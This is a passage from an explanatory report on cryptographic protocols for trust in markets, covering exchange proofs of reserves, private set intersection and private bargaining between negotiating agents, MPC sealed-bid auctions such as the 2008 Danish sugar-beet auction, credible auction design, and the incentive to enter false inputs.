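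The formula also holds only if the exchange can't predict who will check. Ciattaglia and colleagues note that Binance's customers had to download their files from its website, which showed Binance who was checking. Such an exchange could omit only customers who had never downloaded their files. If 0.01% of them checked this time, it could omit 500 and escape notice 95% of the time, even if 1% of all customers checked. Sending every customer the files automatically would make it harder for the exchange to tell who checks.

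Some customers may help the exchange cheat. Mohamed and Karame describe a deal in which a customer lets the exchange record their balance as zero in return for being allowed to withdraw money before others. The customer risks little, because they can still claim later to be a victim.

Mohamed and Karame's remedy is to require a customer's signature for every change to their balance, which auditors can check without seeing the balance. A customer who wanted to help the exchange would have to sign the balance away and could no longer claim it. With 65,536 accounts, their prototype handled 369 updates per second, compared with 0.27 for DAPOL+. A large exchange may need to process about a million updates in three minutes, which is about 15 times the prototype's rate. Customers would also have to look after a signing key, which many of them use an exchange to avoid.

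Without such signatures, a customer whose balance is missing has no cryptographic evidence of it, and an honest exchange can't disprove a false complaint. Dagher and colleagues think resolving such disputes will probably require legal regulation.

### Borrowed coins and debts outside the tree

Even if the exchange includes every customer, it may have borrowed the coins for the day, because a proof of assets shows only that the exchange can use a key, not that it owns the coins. More frequent proofs make such borrowing more expensive. At 10% interest a year, borrowing $100 million for a day costs about $27,000, so an exchange with monthly snapshots could hide a shortfall of that size for about $330,000 a year. With daily proofs, it would have to keep the loan all year, which would cost $10 million. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, would ideally have the proof updated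 after every block of transactions, CriptoNoticias reported. But exchanges keep many keys offline for security, and people have to fetch those keys for each proof that uses them.

Two exchanges could also count the same coins. If both published their addresses at the same time, anyone could spot the overlap, but Provisions hides the addresses. In an optional extension, each exchange therefore publishes a tag for every key it owns. If the private key is x and the public key is xG, the tag is xW, where W is another public point. The same key always gives the same tag, so a tag on two lists shows that both exchanges used the same key. Outsiders still can't match tags to addresses. All exchanges have to use the same block, or they could pass the coins from one to the next. The extension makes the proof of assets about 80% larger and doesn't detect loans from anyone outside the scheme.

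An exchange can understate its debts between snapshots and correct its books before the next one, as Xin, Haghighi and colleagues (2024) point out. Their system, Notus, commits to each account's whole history, so a customer who checks only occasionally can still discover earlier tampering. Proving about 2,000 changed balances took three minutes. Even frequent proofs cover only the past, so they cannot stop hackers or the exchange's owners from stealing the money the next day.

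The tree also omits debts to anyone other than customers. An exchange with 110 coins that owes its customers 100 and a bank 30 would pass every check described here, even though it is 20 coins short. Finding the bank loan requires access to the rest of the books. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* therefore compares firms' holdings on the blockchain with their balance sheets, which cover both assets and liabilities.

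The accountants' reports that exchanges publish with their proofs are often much narrower than an audit. For Binance's first report, the accounting firm Mazars performed only an agreed-upon procedure, which means it made specified checks but gave no overall opinion. BeInCrypto reported that Mazars then stopped working for crypto companies. In March 2023, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, warned investors that proof-of-reserve reports are not audits and provide no meaningful assurance. It noted that the reports may not cover an exchange's liabilities or show whether the exchange borrowed the assets.

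In September 2015, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators in the US, proposed that exchanges should have to demonstrate solvency, preferably with cryptographic proofs. Exchanges can also combine an audit with checks by customers. In 2014, Kraken and OKCoin hired auditors and let customers verify that their own balances were in the data the auditors had seen.

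## How can two agents learn whether a deal exists without revealing their terms?

A deal can depend on more than price. Suppose the buyer could pay 30, 60 or 90 days after delivery, while the seller would accept payment on delivery, after 14 days or after 30 days. Both want to find the terms they share, but neither wants to show its whole list, because the other side would then push for its own favorite item on that list. Private set intersection (PSI) lets two parties learn which items their secret lists have in common and reveals nothing else except how long the lists are.

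Exchanging hashes of the terms wouldn't achieve this, because the buyer could hash every common payment term and look for matches.

### Matching two lists

The oldest kind of PSI uses the same math as Diffie-Hellman key exchange. A public hash function turns each term into a number, and each agent picks a secret exponent. In this small example, all arithmetic is modulo 23, the buyer's exponent is 3, and the seller's is 7.

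1. The buyer raises its three numbers to the power of 3 and sends the results: 8, 4 and 12.
2. The seller raises these to the power of 7 and returns them in the same order: 12, 8 and 16. It also raises its own three numbers to the power of 7 and sends them in random order.
3. The buyer raises the seller's numbers to the power of 3 and looks for matches. It finds 12 in both sets. This was the first number it sent, so the shared term is 30 days.

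| Term | On whose list | Number for the term | After the owner's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Both | 2 | 8 (buyer), 13 (seller) | 12 |
| 60 days | Buyer | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 90 days | Buyer | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| On delivery | Seller | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 14 days | Seller | 9 | 4 | 18 |

The order of the exponents doesn't matter, so a shared term always becomes the same number. The buyer also gets 4 and 18, but it would have to apply the seller's exponent to its guesses to find out which terms those numbers stand for. With arithmetic modulo 23, the buyer could try every exponent. Real systems use elliptic curves, where there are far too many to try.

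The seller can hide which term matched by shuffling the buyer's numbers before returning them. The buyer still finds one match but can't tell which of its terms produced it, so it learns only the number of matches.

### Lists with a million items

Diffie-Hellman PSI needs two exponentiations for every item on either list. *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern versions take tens of seconds for lists of 2²⁰ (about a million) items.

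Faster methods build on the oblivious pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn an item into a random-looking string. In the oblivious version, the buyer gets the string for its item without learning the seller's key, and the seller doesn't learn the item. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) gives a simple version. The buyer hashes its item, raises the hash to a random power r and sends the result. The seller raises that to the power of its key K and returns it. The buyer then removes r, which leaves the hash to the power of K. Once the buyer has strings for all its items, the seller computes and sends the strings for its own items, and the buyer looks for matches.

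This version still needs exponentiations for every item. Ling and colleagues replace nearly all of them with hashing. For two lists of a million items, the buyer creates 80 pairs of random keys, and the seller gets one key from each pair by oblivious transfer. For each pair, the buyer hashes every item on its list with both keys, which gives two bits per item, and stores their XOR in a compact table. For items that aren't on the buyer's list, the table returns random bits.

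The seller then hashes its own items. If it holds the first key of a pair, it gets the buyer's first bit directly, and if it holds the second, it gets that bit by adding the XOR from the table. For a shared item, the seller therefore gets the same 80 bits as the buyer. For any other item, it gets a string that the buyer can't predict. The seller sends hashes of its strings for the buyer to compare.

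Ling and colleagues timed this protocol and two older ones on the same laptop, with a million items on each side.

| Protocol | Local network | 100 Mbps | 10 Mbps | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method from 2016, based on oblivious transfer | 2.6 s | 11.5 s | 91.1 s | 114 MB |
| Method from 2022, based on correlated random numbers | 1.03 s | 3.7 s | 26 s | 32 MB |
| Ling and colleagues, semi-honest | 0.74 s | 3.3 s | 25.8 s | 30 MB |
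| Ling and colleagues, malicious | 0.76 s | 3.8 s | 29.1 s | 36 MB |

For the older methods, *Efficient Batched Oblivious PRF with Applications to Private Set Intersection* had reported 4.3 seconds and *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* (2022) had reported 0.37 seconds. On equal hardware, the ranking is the same but the gap is much smaller. On a slow connection, the newest protocol has almost no advantage over the one from 2022. Protection against malicious parties adds little time in either setting.

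Lists of very different lengths, such as a marketplace's catalogue and one agent's wish list, need other methods. In *Leap*, Heimberger, Kales and colleagues (2025) matched 16 million items against 32,000 in two minutes, with preparation taking more than half of that time.

### Counts, thresholds and sums

Agents may want to know only whether they have enough in common to start talking. In circuit PSI, the parties receive secret shares of whether each item matches, instead of the result itself. They can then use ordinary MPC to count the matches, test whether there are at least two, or add up amounts attached to the matching items. Ling and colleagues offer these variants only with semi-honest security, because the hashing method that keeps the circuits small is hard to protect against malicious parties.

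Google has used a variant that reveals a count and a sum. Mihaela Ion and colleagues, who worked on it, described it in *On Deploying Secure Computing* (2020). Google knows who saw an advertisement, and a merchant knows who bought something and for how much. The protocol lets them learn how many people are on both lists and how much those people spent in total. The team kept to the Diffie-Hellman approach even though faster protocols existed, because the computation could run overnight and sending data cost more than computing.

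### Bargaining over several issues

For a single price, the agents can use the garbled comparison circuit described earlier, which returns one bit in about 0.2 seconds between continents. A package of terms is harder, because the agents have to search for a good combination. Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025) run this search inside MPC in *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation*. Each issue, such as a warranty or express delivery, is either in the package or out. Each agent has a secret value for every issue, and each issue included uses up part of a shared budget. The search looks for the package with the highest total value that fits the budget.

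They tested two search methods. Hill climbing starts with a random package, adds or removes one random issue, and keeps the change if the total value rises. It can get stuck at a package that no single change improves. To avoid this, simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse package, but less often as the search goes on. The usual acceptance rule needs an exponential, which is slow to compute in MPC, so the protocol compares a secret random number with a preset threshold instead.

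An older protocol by Fujita, Ito and Klein hid the agents' values but revealed every package the search tried and whether it accepted the change. An observer could infer preferences from this history. The new protocol hides the history too, but it is much slower. With 17 agents and at most 100 search steps, simulated annealing took 10,659 seconds, almost three hours, compared with 677 seconds for the older level of privacy. The parties exchanged about 2.3 terabytes instead of 71 gigabytes. These times exclude network delay because everything ran on one laptop. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a single gigabit connection would take another five hours.

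With two agents, the measured steps took about a minute, which is acceptable for many negotiations. They took 500 seconds with 8 agents and 7,527 seconds with 16, a 15-fold increase. Sakuma and colleagues suggest that the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, which would mean only a fourfold increase. Running 16 agents on an 11-core laptop may explain part of the difference. Generating secret random numbers was the main bottleneck and took 70% of the measured time with 16 agents.

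The protocol also publishes the total value of the final package. Among 17 agents, little can be learned about any one of them from this total, but if there are only two, each can subtract its own value to find the other's. If the total is 12 and the package is worth 8 to the buyer, the buyer can work out that it is worth 4 to the seller.

### Bargaining on the agents' own devices

In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026), two agents see each other's offers but not each other's price limits. They first run a private check that returns only whether their price ranges overlap. If the ranges overlap, the agents exchange offers for up to ten rounds, each with a zero-knowledge proof that the price lies within the sender's secret range. When the offers are nearly equal, the agents settle on the midpoint.

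In simulated insurance and procurement negotiations, with 150 trials per setting, 87% ended in an acceptable agreement, 8 percentage points more than without the overlap check. The check can't create deals, so it raises the rate by stopping negotiations where no deal is possible before they count as failures.

Roy and Singh report that a whole negotiation takes 520 to 580 milliseconds, which is hard to reconcile with the times for its individual steps. On a fast device, the overlap check takes 120 milliseconds, verifying the other agent's software takes 45, and each proof takes 80. A negotiation of medium complexity has about six rounds, so these steps alone should take around 650 milliseconds. Roy and Singh acknowledge that an observer could infer an agent's limit from the timing and size of its offers. They propose random variation as a defence but haven't built or tested it.

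### What the result gives away

Even a perfect protocol reveals its result. If the result is a price midway between the two agents' limits, a buyer with a limit of 70 who sees a price of 60 can work out that the seller's limit is 50.

A coarser result reveals less. If the protocol rounds the midpoint to the nearest 10, a price of 60 tells this buyer only that the seller's limit is between about 40 and 60. But rounding can also prevent a deal. If the buyer's limit is 64 and the seller's is 61, the midpoint of 62.5 rounds to 60, which the seller won't accept.

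The protocol could also draw a random price between the two limits. The average price is still 60 and no deal is lost, but both sides must accept a price set by chance. If the price is 57, the buyer learns that the seller's limit is at most 57. The buyer can also infer that the limit is more likely to be near 57 than far below it, because any particular price is more likely to be drawn from a narrow range. If the buyer initially thought all limits equally likely, it should now consider a limit of 57 about five times as likely as a limit of 0.

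Repeating the protocol is more dangerous. If it returns only "deal" or "no deal" and the seller runs it again whenever the buyer asks, the buyer can find the seller's limit in at most seven sessions by halving the range of possible limits each time. If the limit is 50, for example, the buyer can find it by entering 50, 25, 38, 44, 47 and 49 in turn.

When the agents compare lists, a buyer can learn the seller's whole list in one session by entering every possible payment term. A protocol that reveals only the number of matches doesn't prevent this kind of probing, because a buyer that enters a single term learns from a count of 1 that the term is on the seller's list.

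### Limiting what a party can ask

The seller can refuse to run the protocol more than once with the same buyer, but this also shuts out an honest buyer whose budget has changed, and a dishonest buyer may return under another name. Alternatively, the buyer can commit to its limit and prove in every session that it used the committed number, so repeating the protocol returns the same answer. Under either rule, the buyer may still enter a false number the first time.

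Making every "deal" binding does not stop a buyer from searching for the lowest price the seller would accept. The buyer can enter 10, then 20, then 30, with no penalty for each "no deal". The first "deal" then commits it to buy at close to that lowest price.

For lists, the seller can cap the number of items, though this misses some matches. The protocol must enforce the cap. In *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI*, Han, Kim and colleagues found a flaw in the security proof of an existing protocol and showed practical attacks in which a malicious party packs more items into its encoded table than it declared and tests them all. Ling and colleagues make this harder by having the seller choose a random value that goes into every hash, so the buyer can't prepare the extra items in advance. Han and colleagues also suggested a time limit for the buyer's reply, but Ling and colleagues consider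 it impractical because any realistic limit would leave enough time to cheat.

Certified lists are stricter because an issuer signs each item and the protocol accepts only signed ones. A supplier could then enter the safety certificates it holds, but not every certificate that exists. Both sides must trust the issuer, and no issuer can certify which payment terms an agent would accept.

The protocol can also occasionally give a wrong answer. If 10% of its answers are wrong, a single "no deal" is no longer conclusive, but honest agents lose some deals and waste time on others. A patient buyer can still ask each of the seven questions three times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the buyer finds the seller's limit in 21 sessions with a probability of about 82%, so noise works only together with a cap on the number of sessions.

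### Reading a limit from the offers

Agents that bargain in the open also reveal information through their offers. Suppose the buyer starts from 40 and raises its offer in equal steps until it reaches its limit of 70 in the third round. A seller that knows this rule and sees offers of 50 and 60 can predict that the third offer, and so the buyer's limit, will be 70. Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this, because the seller infers the limit from offers the buyer has to send.

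In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) tests a defence that adds random noise to each offer. The noise is largest in the early rounds and shrinks towards the end, so it doesn't spoil an agreement that is close. If the noise pushes an offer above the buyer's limit, the agent lowers the offer to the limit.

The goal is differential privacy, which means that similar limits should produce similar offers. For any two limits θ and θ′ that differ by at most a chosen amount, and any set S of possible offer sequences,

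Pr[offers in S, given θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[offers in S, given θ′] + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less the offers reveal.

Rani generated 3,000 synthetic negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of model to guess the budget. A guess counted as correct if it was within $300, which is 5% of the range. Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10% of the time.

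| | Gradient-boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 81.7% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| With noise | 38.5% | 40.2% | 32.5% |

The defence roughly halves the attackers' accuracy but leaves it at three to four times the level of blind guessing. With the defence, the share of negotiations that succeeded fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and reaching agreement took about 43% longer. Rani reports a slight gain in utility, from 0.890 to 0.908, but calculates utility as the final price divided by the agent's limit, so a buyer with a limit of 70 would be worse off, paying about 63.6 instead of 62.3.

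The synthetic buyers all followed one simple formula that ends exactly at their limit, which makes their limits unusually easy to infer. Real negotiators may reveal less even without the noise, so the noise could help them less.

The attackers in the table had also trained only on offers without noise. In a later test, Rani let the neural network adapt to the noisy offers, and its accuracy rose only slightly, from 32.5% to 34.1%. The small rise is encouraging, but Rani didn't repeat the test with the random forest, which had reached 40.2% without adapting.

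The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It assumes that the agent caps offers at a public ceiling, but in the experiments the agent capped them at its secret limit. Offers that repeatedly stop at the same number then reveal that limit. Even with a public ceiling, the noise in the last round is so small that Rani's formula gives ε = 20 for that round alone. The guarantee would then allow some offers to be almost 500 million times as likely under one limit as under another. Rani acknowledges that the total ε may be large and relies on the measured accuracy instead.

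The noise changes only the amounts, so a seller can still learn from how quickly the buyer responds. The tests cover attackers that only watch, not a seller that chooses its counteroffers to find the buyer's limit.

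## How is an auction run on bids that nobody sees?

Whoever runs a sealed-bid auction learns what every bidder is willing to pay. The temptation to misuse this knowledge is greatest in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, and so can safely bid the item's full value. In *Privacy Preserving Auctions and Mechanism Design*, Naor, Pinkas and Sumner describe a bidder who offers $1,000 and is told that the second-highest bid was $999, but can't tell whether anyone really bid that much. Even an auctioneer who honestly charges $600 can use the $1,000 bid the next day to set a minimum price of $999 on an identical item.

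*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) collects real cases. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. Some online advertising exchanges raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out invented bids to make demand look higher.

An intermediary can also leak secrets. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells how Goethe tried to find out what a poem was worth to his publisher. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that.

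### Splitting the auctioneer in two

In 1999, Naor and colleagues proposed a remedy that adds a second company, the auction issuer. It prepares a garbled circuit that finds the winner and the price. Bidders send encrypted bids to the auctioneer, who forwards parts of them to the issuer. The issuer can decrypt those parts but can't work out the bids from them. It returns the circuit with the matching labels, and the auctioneer evaluates the circuit. In a second-price auction, the auctioneer learns who won and what the winner pays, but not the winning bid. Each bidder sends a single message and can check the result afterwards.

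The bids stay secret unless the auctioneer and the issuer collude. *Fully private auctions in a constant number of rounds* (2003) describes a protocol that needs no auctioneer and that anyone can verify.

### Why Danish farmers needed an auction

The first large auction of this kind was the Danish sugar-beet auction. Farmers used it to trade contracts that gave them the right and the duty to deliver a certain quantity of beets to Danisco. When the EU drastically cut its support for sugar beet, the contracts had to move to the farms where growing beets was still most profitable. Farmers had rarely traded them, and mostly in private deals, so the industry needed a national market.

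Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* why nobody in the industry could run the auction alone. Danisco could have used the farmers' bids against them when it renegotiated the contracts, and even the fear of that could have distorted the bids. The growers' association, DKS, couldn't run the auction without Danisco, because Danisco administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy would have been very expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on who could see the data and who was liable for a leak.

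Danisco, DKS and the research project SIMAP therefore shared the auctioneer's role, with one server each.

### A double auction by hand

In a double auction, many buyers and sellers trade at a single price. Each buyer states how much it would buy at every possible price, and each seller how much it would sell. The auctioneer looks for the clearing price, at which total demand equals total supply. The example below has four bids, in tons.

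| Price | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Buyer 2 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total demand** | 90 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Seller 1 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| Seller 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total supply** | 0 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

As the price rises, demand falls and supply grows, so the auctioneer can start in the middle of the price range. At 60, demand is at least as large as supply, so the clearing price is 60 or more. At 70, demand is smaller than supply, so it is below 70. The clearing price is therefore 60.

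The auction then discloses the price and what each bidder trades: buyer 1 buys 30 tons, buyer 2 buys 10, seller 1 sells 25 and seller 2 sells 15. The rest of the table stays secret, including that buyer 1 would still have bought 20 tons at 70. Such figures would be valuable to a company that is the only customer for beets, so Bogetoft and colleagues rejected a simpler design in which one party removes the names from the encrypted bids and another decrypts them.

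If seller 2 offered only 10 tons at 60, no price would match supply and demand exactly. The Danish auction had agreed rules for this case, and the servers could open a few extra bids to apply them.

### How the servers found the price

The real auction had 4,000 possible prices, so each bid was a list of 4,000 quantities. Farmers typed their bids into a small browser program that encrypted them and sent them to a database. The three servers could stay offline until bidding closed.

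Bogetoft and colleagues describe a compact way to encrypt such a list. Suppose one of the quantities is 70. The program picks three random keys and derives a mask from each, for example 12, 30 and 45. It uploads the sum of the quantity and the masks, 157, along with the keys in encrypted form. Server 1 can decrypt every key except the one for 12, server 2 every key except the one for 30, and server 3 every key except the one for 45. No server can remove all the masks, but each can compute a share:

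- Server 1: 157 − 30/2 − 2 × 45/3 = 112
- Server 2: 157 + 12 − 45/3 = 154
- Server 3: 157 + 2 × 12 + 30/2 = 196

These shares lie on the line 70 + 42x, as in the secret sharing described earlier, so any two of them are enough to recover 70. The same three keys produce masks for all 4,000 quantities, so the program uploads one number per price instead of three.

Each server adds up its own shares to get shares of total demand and total supply at a price. If both totals are below 128, the servers can compare them by computing 128 + demand − supply, which is at least 128 exactly when demand is at least as large as supply. At a price of 70 in the table, this gives 128 + 20 − 70 = 78, and opening that number would reveal that supply exceeds demand by 50 tons. The servers therefore subtract a random number that they hold only as shared bits, and open the masked result. They then use that result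 and the shared bits to compute a single bit that shows whether the original number was at least 128.

Making the answer to each comparison public reveals nothing beyond the final price, because anyone who knows that price can work out the answers. Each comparison halves the range of possible prices, so about 12 are enough to find the final price among 4,000. With Bogetoft and colleagues' improvements, a comparison takes fewer than ten rounds of communication, while an earlier method needed more than 100.

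### What happened in January 2008

The computation ran on 14 January 2008, on three laptops connected by a local network. Representatives of the three organisations started it by inserting USB sticks with their keys and entering their passwords. The auction transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights.

Bogetoft and colleagues count 1,229 bidders, each of whom could submit a bid to buy, a bid to sell, or both. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports about 2,400 bids, which is consistent with the number of bidders if it counts buy and sell bids separately.

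The computation lasted about thirty minutes, according to ERCIM News. The servers spent most of this time decrypting shares, according to Talviste (2015) in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*. Bogetoft and colleagues saw the same pattern in tests with random bids, where decryption took most of the time from about 500 farmers upward. Decryption takes longer with every additional farmer, while the number of comparisons depends only on the number of prices. In the actual auction, the 1,229 bidders produced about 9 million numbers to decrypt. When an auction sells a single item to the highest bidder, by contrast, every additional bidder requires more comparisons.

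In an online survey, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential, 18% didn't know and 3% disagreed. They answered after bidding, so the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because they didn't trust the system.

### Whom the farmers had to trust

The protocol protected the bids against any one of the three servers, even if that server colluded with any number of bidders, as long as everyone followed the instructions. This is called semi-honest security with an honest majority. Two servers that pooled their keys could have read every bid. A single server that deviated from the protocol could have falsified the result, because the others didn't check its messages.

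Bogetoft and colleagues defend this choice by saying that none of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of active cheating. The organisations wanted to avoid holding sensitive data and being responsible for it. The system also didn't check whether farmers had tampered with the bidding program, although the paper describes a slower version that accepts only well-formed bids.

### Why few auctions followed

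The sugar-beet auction ran again in later years. Three of its designers co-founded Partisia, which sells MPC. Talviste describes a similar service, Energiauktion.dk, which bought electricity for small and medium-sized Danish companies through auctions run with MPC. Its servers ran in Amazon's cloud, so the parties relied on a single provider for the machines.

The organisers' accounts suggest some reasons for the slow adoption. Danisco and DKS mainly needed a market, and Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge that a cheap electronic exchange, "secure or not", was a major attraction. It was cheap partly because a research team built it for free. Bogetoft and colleagues expect the cost per auction to fall as others reuse the software, but concede that the experiment didn't produce a business plan.

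An Estonian case outside auctions supports the same conclusion. In 2011, the country's IT industry association used MPC twice to collect financial figures from its members. Its board then decided it didn't need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method. Although three companies hosted the servers, one person administered all three for lack of resources and could have reconstructed the data. Naor and colleagues had warned in 1999 that auction servers might all end up under the same management.

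Some markets solved the problem more simply by changing the auction rule. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) reports that major advertising exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions because their customers wanted transparency. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so the auctioneer has no second price to misstate.

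### Auctions in which cheating doesn't pay

Akbarpour and Li turn this observation into a general test. They assume that the auctioneer talks to each bidder in private. A deviation from the rules is safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. For example, charging $999 to someone who bid $1,000 is safe in a second-price auction, because another bidder might have offered $999. An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the auctioneer more than following the rules.

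They show that an auction designed to bring in the most revenue can have at most two of three desirable properties.

| Format | One sealed bid per bidder | Truthful bidding is optimal | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

An ascending auction is credible because an auctioneer who invents a bid to push up the price risks losing the last real bidder and leaving the item unsold. But bidders must respond many times, which is impractical for an online advertisement that has to be sold in milliseconds.

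The result assumes that only the winner pays and that bidders' values are independent. It also depends on what bidders know about the seller. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) finds that even the best first-price auction isn't credible if the seller's costs are secret. The seller can look at one bid and present it to the next bidder as the minimum price. The next bidder can't object, because high costs would justify the same minimum. The ascending auction remains credible in their model.

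### What commitments add

Ferreira and Weinberg avoid the three-way choice with a two-round auction. Bidders first send commitments to their bids, which the auctioneer forwards to everyone. The bidders then open their commitments, and the auctioneer forwards the openings too, so the auctioneer can't invent a bid of $999 after seeing one of $1,000.

But the auctioneer can plant fake bidders in the first round and decide later which of their bids to open. Suppose a single real bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. An honest auctioneer does best with a minimum price of 50, selling half the time and earning 25 on average. A dishonest one also commits to a fake bid of 80. If the real bid is above 80, which happens 20% of the time, the auctioneer opens the fake bid and collects 80. If the real bid is between 50 and 80, the auctioneer leaves the fake one unopened and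 collects 50. The average rises to 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 31.

The auction can't wait until everyone has opened their bid, because honest bidders sometimes lose their connection. Ferreira and Weinberg instead fine anyone who doesn't open a bid and pay the fine to the winner. With a fine of 50, the dishonest auctioneer earns nothing when the real bid is between 50 and 80, and its average earnings fall to 16, which is less than it would earn by being honest.

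A fine equal to the best minimum price is enough whenever very high values are rare, as they are in this example. If values have a known maximum, a fine above that maximum always works. But some distributions have such long tails that no fine is large enough. For example, if the chance that a bidder's value exceeds x is 1/x, an honest seller earns 1 on average. A seller who submits ten fake bids, spaced far apart and far above the fine, earns at least 9.8 after paying fines. The seller rarely pays them because most real bids are below all the fake ones.

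This auction keeps bids secret only until the second round, when everyone sees them. Hiding them permanently requires MPC. The bidders can't safely run an honest-majority protocol among themselves, because the auctioneer could register thousands of fake participants. A public blockchain would ensure all bidders see the same list of commitments, but it wouldn't show which ones came from real bidders.

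### A secret rule that bidders can check

Sometimes the seller wants to hide the auction rule itself, because a minimum price can reveal the seller's costs. Canetti and colleagues show how a seller can commit to a rule, prove that the rule rewards truthful bids, and later prove that the auction followed it, all without ever publishing the rule.

In the simplest case, the seller commits to a secret price of 50, one bit at a time. The buyer then states how much it values the item. If the buyer says 70, the seller opens the commitments and the buyer pays 50. If the buyer says 40, the seller proves that the price is at least 41 and reveals nothing else.

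| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret price, 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Public number, 41 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For each 1 in the public number, the secret price must have a 1 either in the same position or in an earlier position where the public number has a 0. Position 2 meets the first condition, and positions 4 and 7 meet the second because of the 1 in position 3. The seller uses the same trick as in the bit-by-bit range proof to show that at least one of the two conditions holds for each 1, without revealing which. Canetti and colleagues consider the computation light enough for a smartwatch.

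A buyer can't gain by lying about its value when there is a single fixed price, but it sometimes can under more complicated rules. Suppose the seller charges one secret price for a 50% chance of getting the item and another for the remaining 50%. The buyer gets the first half only if half its stated value covers the first price, and it then gets the second half only if the same amount covers the second price. If the prices are 30 and 20, a buyer with a value of 55 gets nothing by telling the truth, because 27.5 is less than 30. By claiming 60, it gets the item for 50. Canetti and colleagues prove that honesty is always optimal if the first price is no higher than the second. So before the buyer says anything, the seller proves that the two committed prices meet this condition.

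The same approach works for any rule that a computer can apply, including a second-price auction with a secret minimum price. If all bidders receive the same commitment, the seller can't raise the minimum after seeing a bid. The seller can still enter a fake bidder, because the proof shows only that the seller applied the rule correctly to the bids it received.

The buyer also reveals its bid. A seller who learns that the buyer bid 70 must still sell at 50 this time but can ask for more next time, as in Naor and colleagues' example of the $999 minimum. An earlier version of Canetti and colleagues' paper described an extension that hides both the rule and the bids. They caution that hiding bids without an intermediary gives bidders more ways to act strategically, including threats.

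## What if the parties enter false inputs?

A buyer whose real limit is 70 can enter 55 in a secure protocol. The protocol then computes the correct result for 55 and keeps that number secret. This doesn't count as a breach of security, because the buyer could also have told the ideal intermediary 55. Zero-knowledge proofs that each message follows the protocol don't prevent it, because they don't check whether the committed input is true.

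McGrew, Porter and Shoham, in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, note that most papers on secure computation take the parties' inputs as given and analyse only deviations from the protocol. Whether the parties have a reason to enter true inputs is a separate question, and the answer depends on the kind of input.

A bank can certify a balance and a regulator can certify a licence, so a protocol can require a signature on such inputs. Other facts, such as a promised delivery date, can be checked only later. The parties can commit to them and agree on a penalty for lying. If a party gains 10 by lying and an audit has a 5% chance of exposing the lie, any penalty above 200 makes it unprofitable. But the buyer's limit of 70 exists only in its preferences. No third party can certify it and no later audit can establish it, so the only remedy is a rule that gives the buyer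 no reason to lie.

### A rule that rewards honesty

The second-price auction is such a rule. Suppose a bidder values an item at 70 and the highest rival bid is 60. Any bid above 60 wins, and the price is 60, so bidding 65 or 90 instead of 70 changes nothing. A bid of 55 would lose an item the bidder could have bought for 60. If the highest rival bid is 80, the bidder can win only by bidding more than 80 and paying 80 for an item it values at 70. An honest bid is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever the rivals do. William Vickrey published this argument in 1961.

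A second-price auction encourages honest bids because a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what they pay if they win. A fixed price has the same property. Suppose the price is 60 and the deal is binding if both parties say yes. A buyer with a limit of 70 risks missing a good deal by saying no, and a buyer with a limit of 50 risks overpaying by saying yes.

One could try the same approach with a buyer and a seller who have no fixed price. The buyer would pay the seller's limit, 50, and the seller would receive the buyer's limit, 70. Neither could improve its own price by lying, so both would be honest. But someone else would have to supply the difference of 20, which is the entire gain from the trade.

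### Why a midpoint price rewards lying

With a midpoint price, each party's number affects what it pays or receives. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed bargaining in which both sides submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's.

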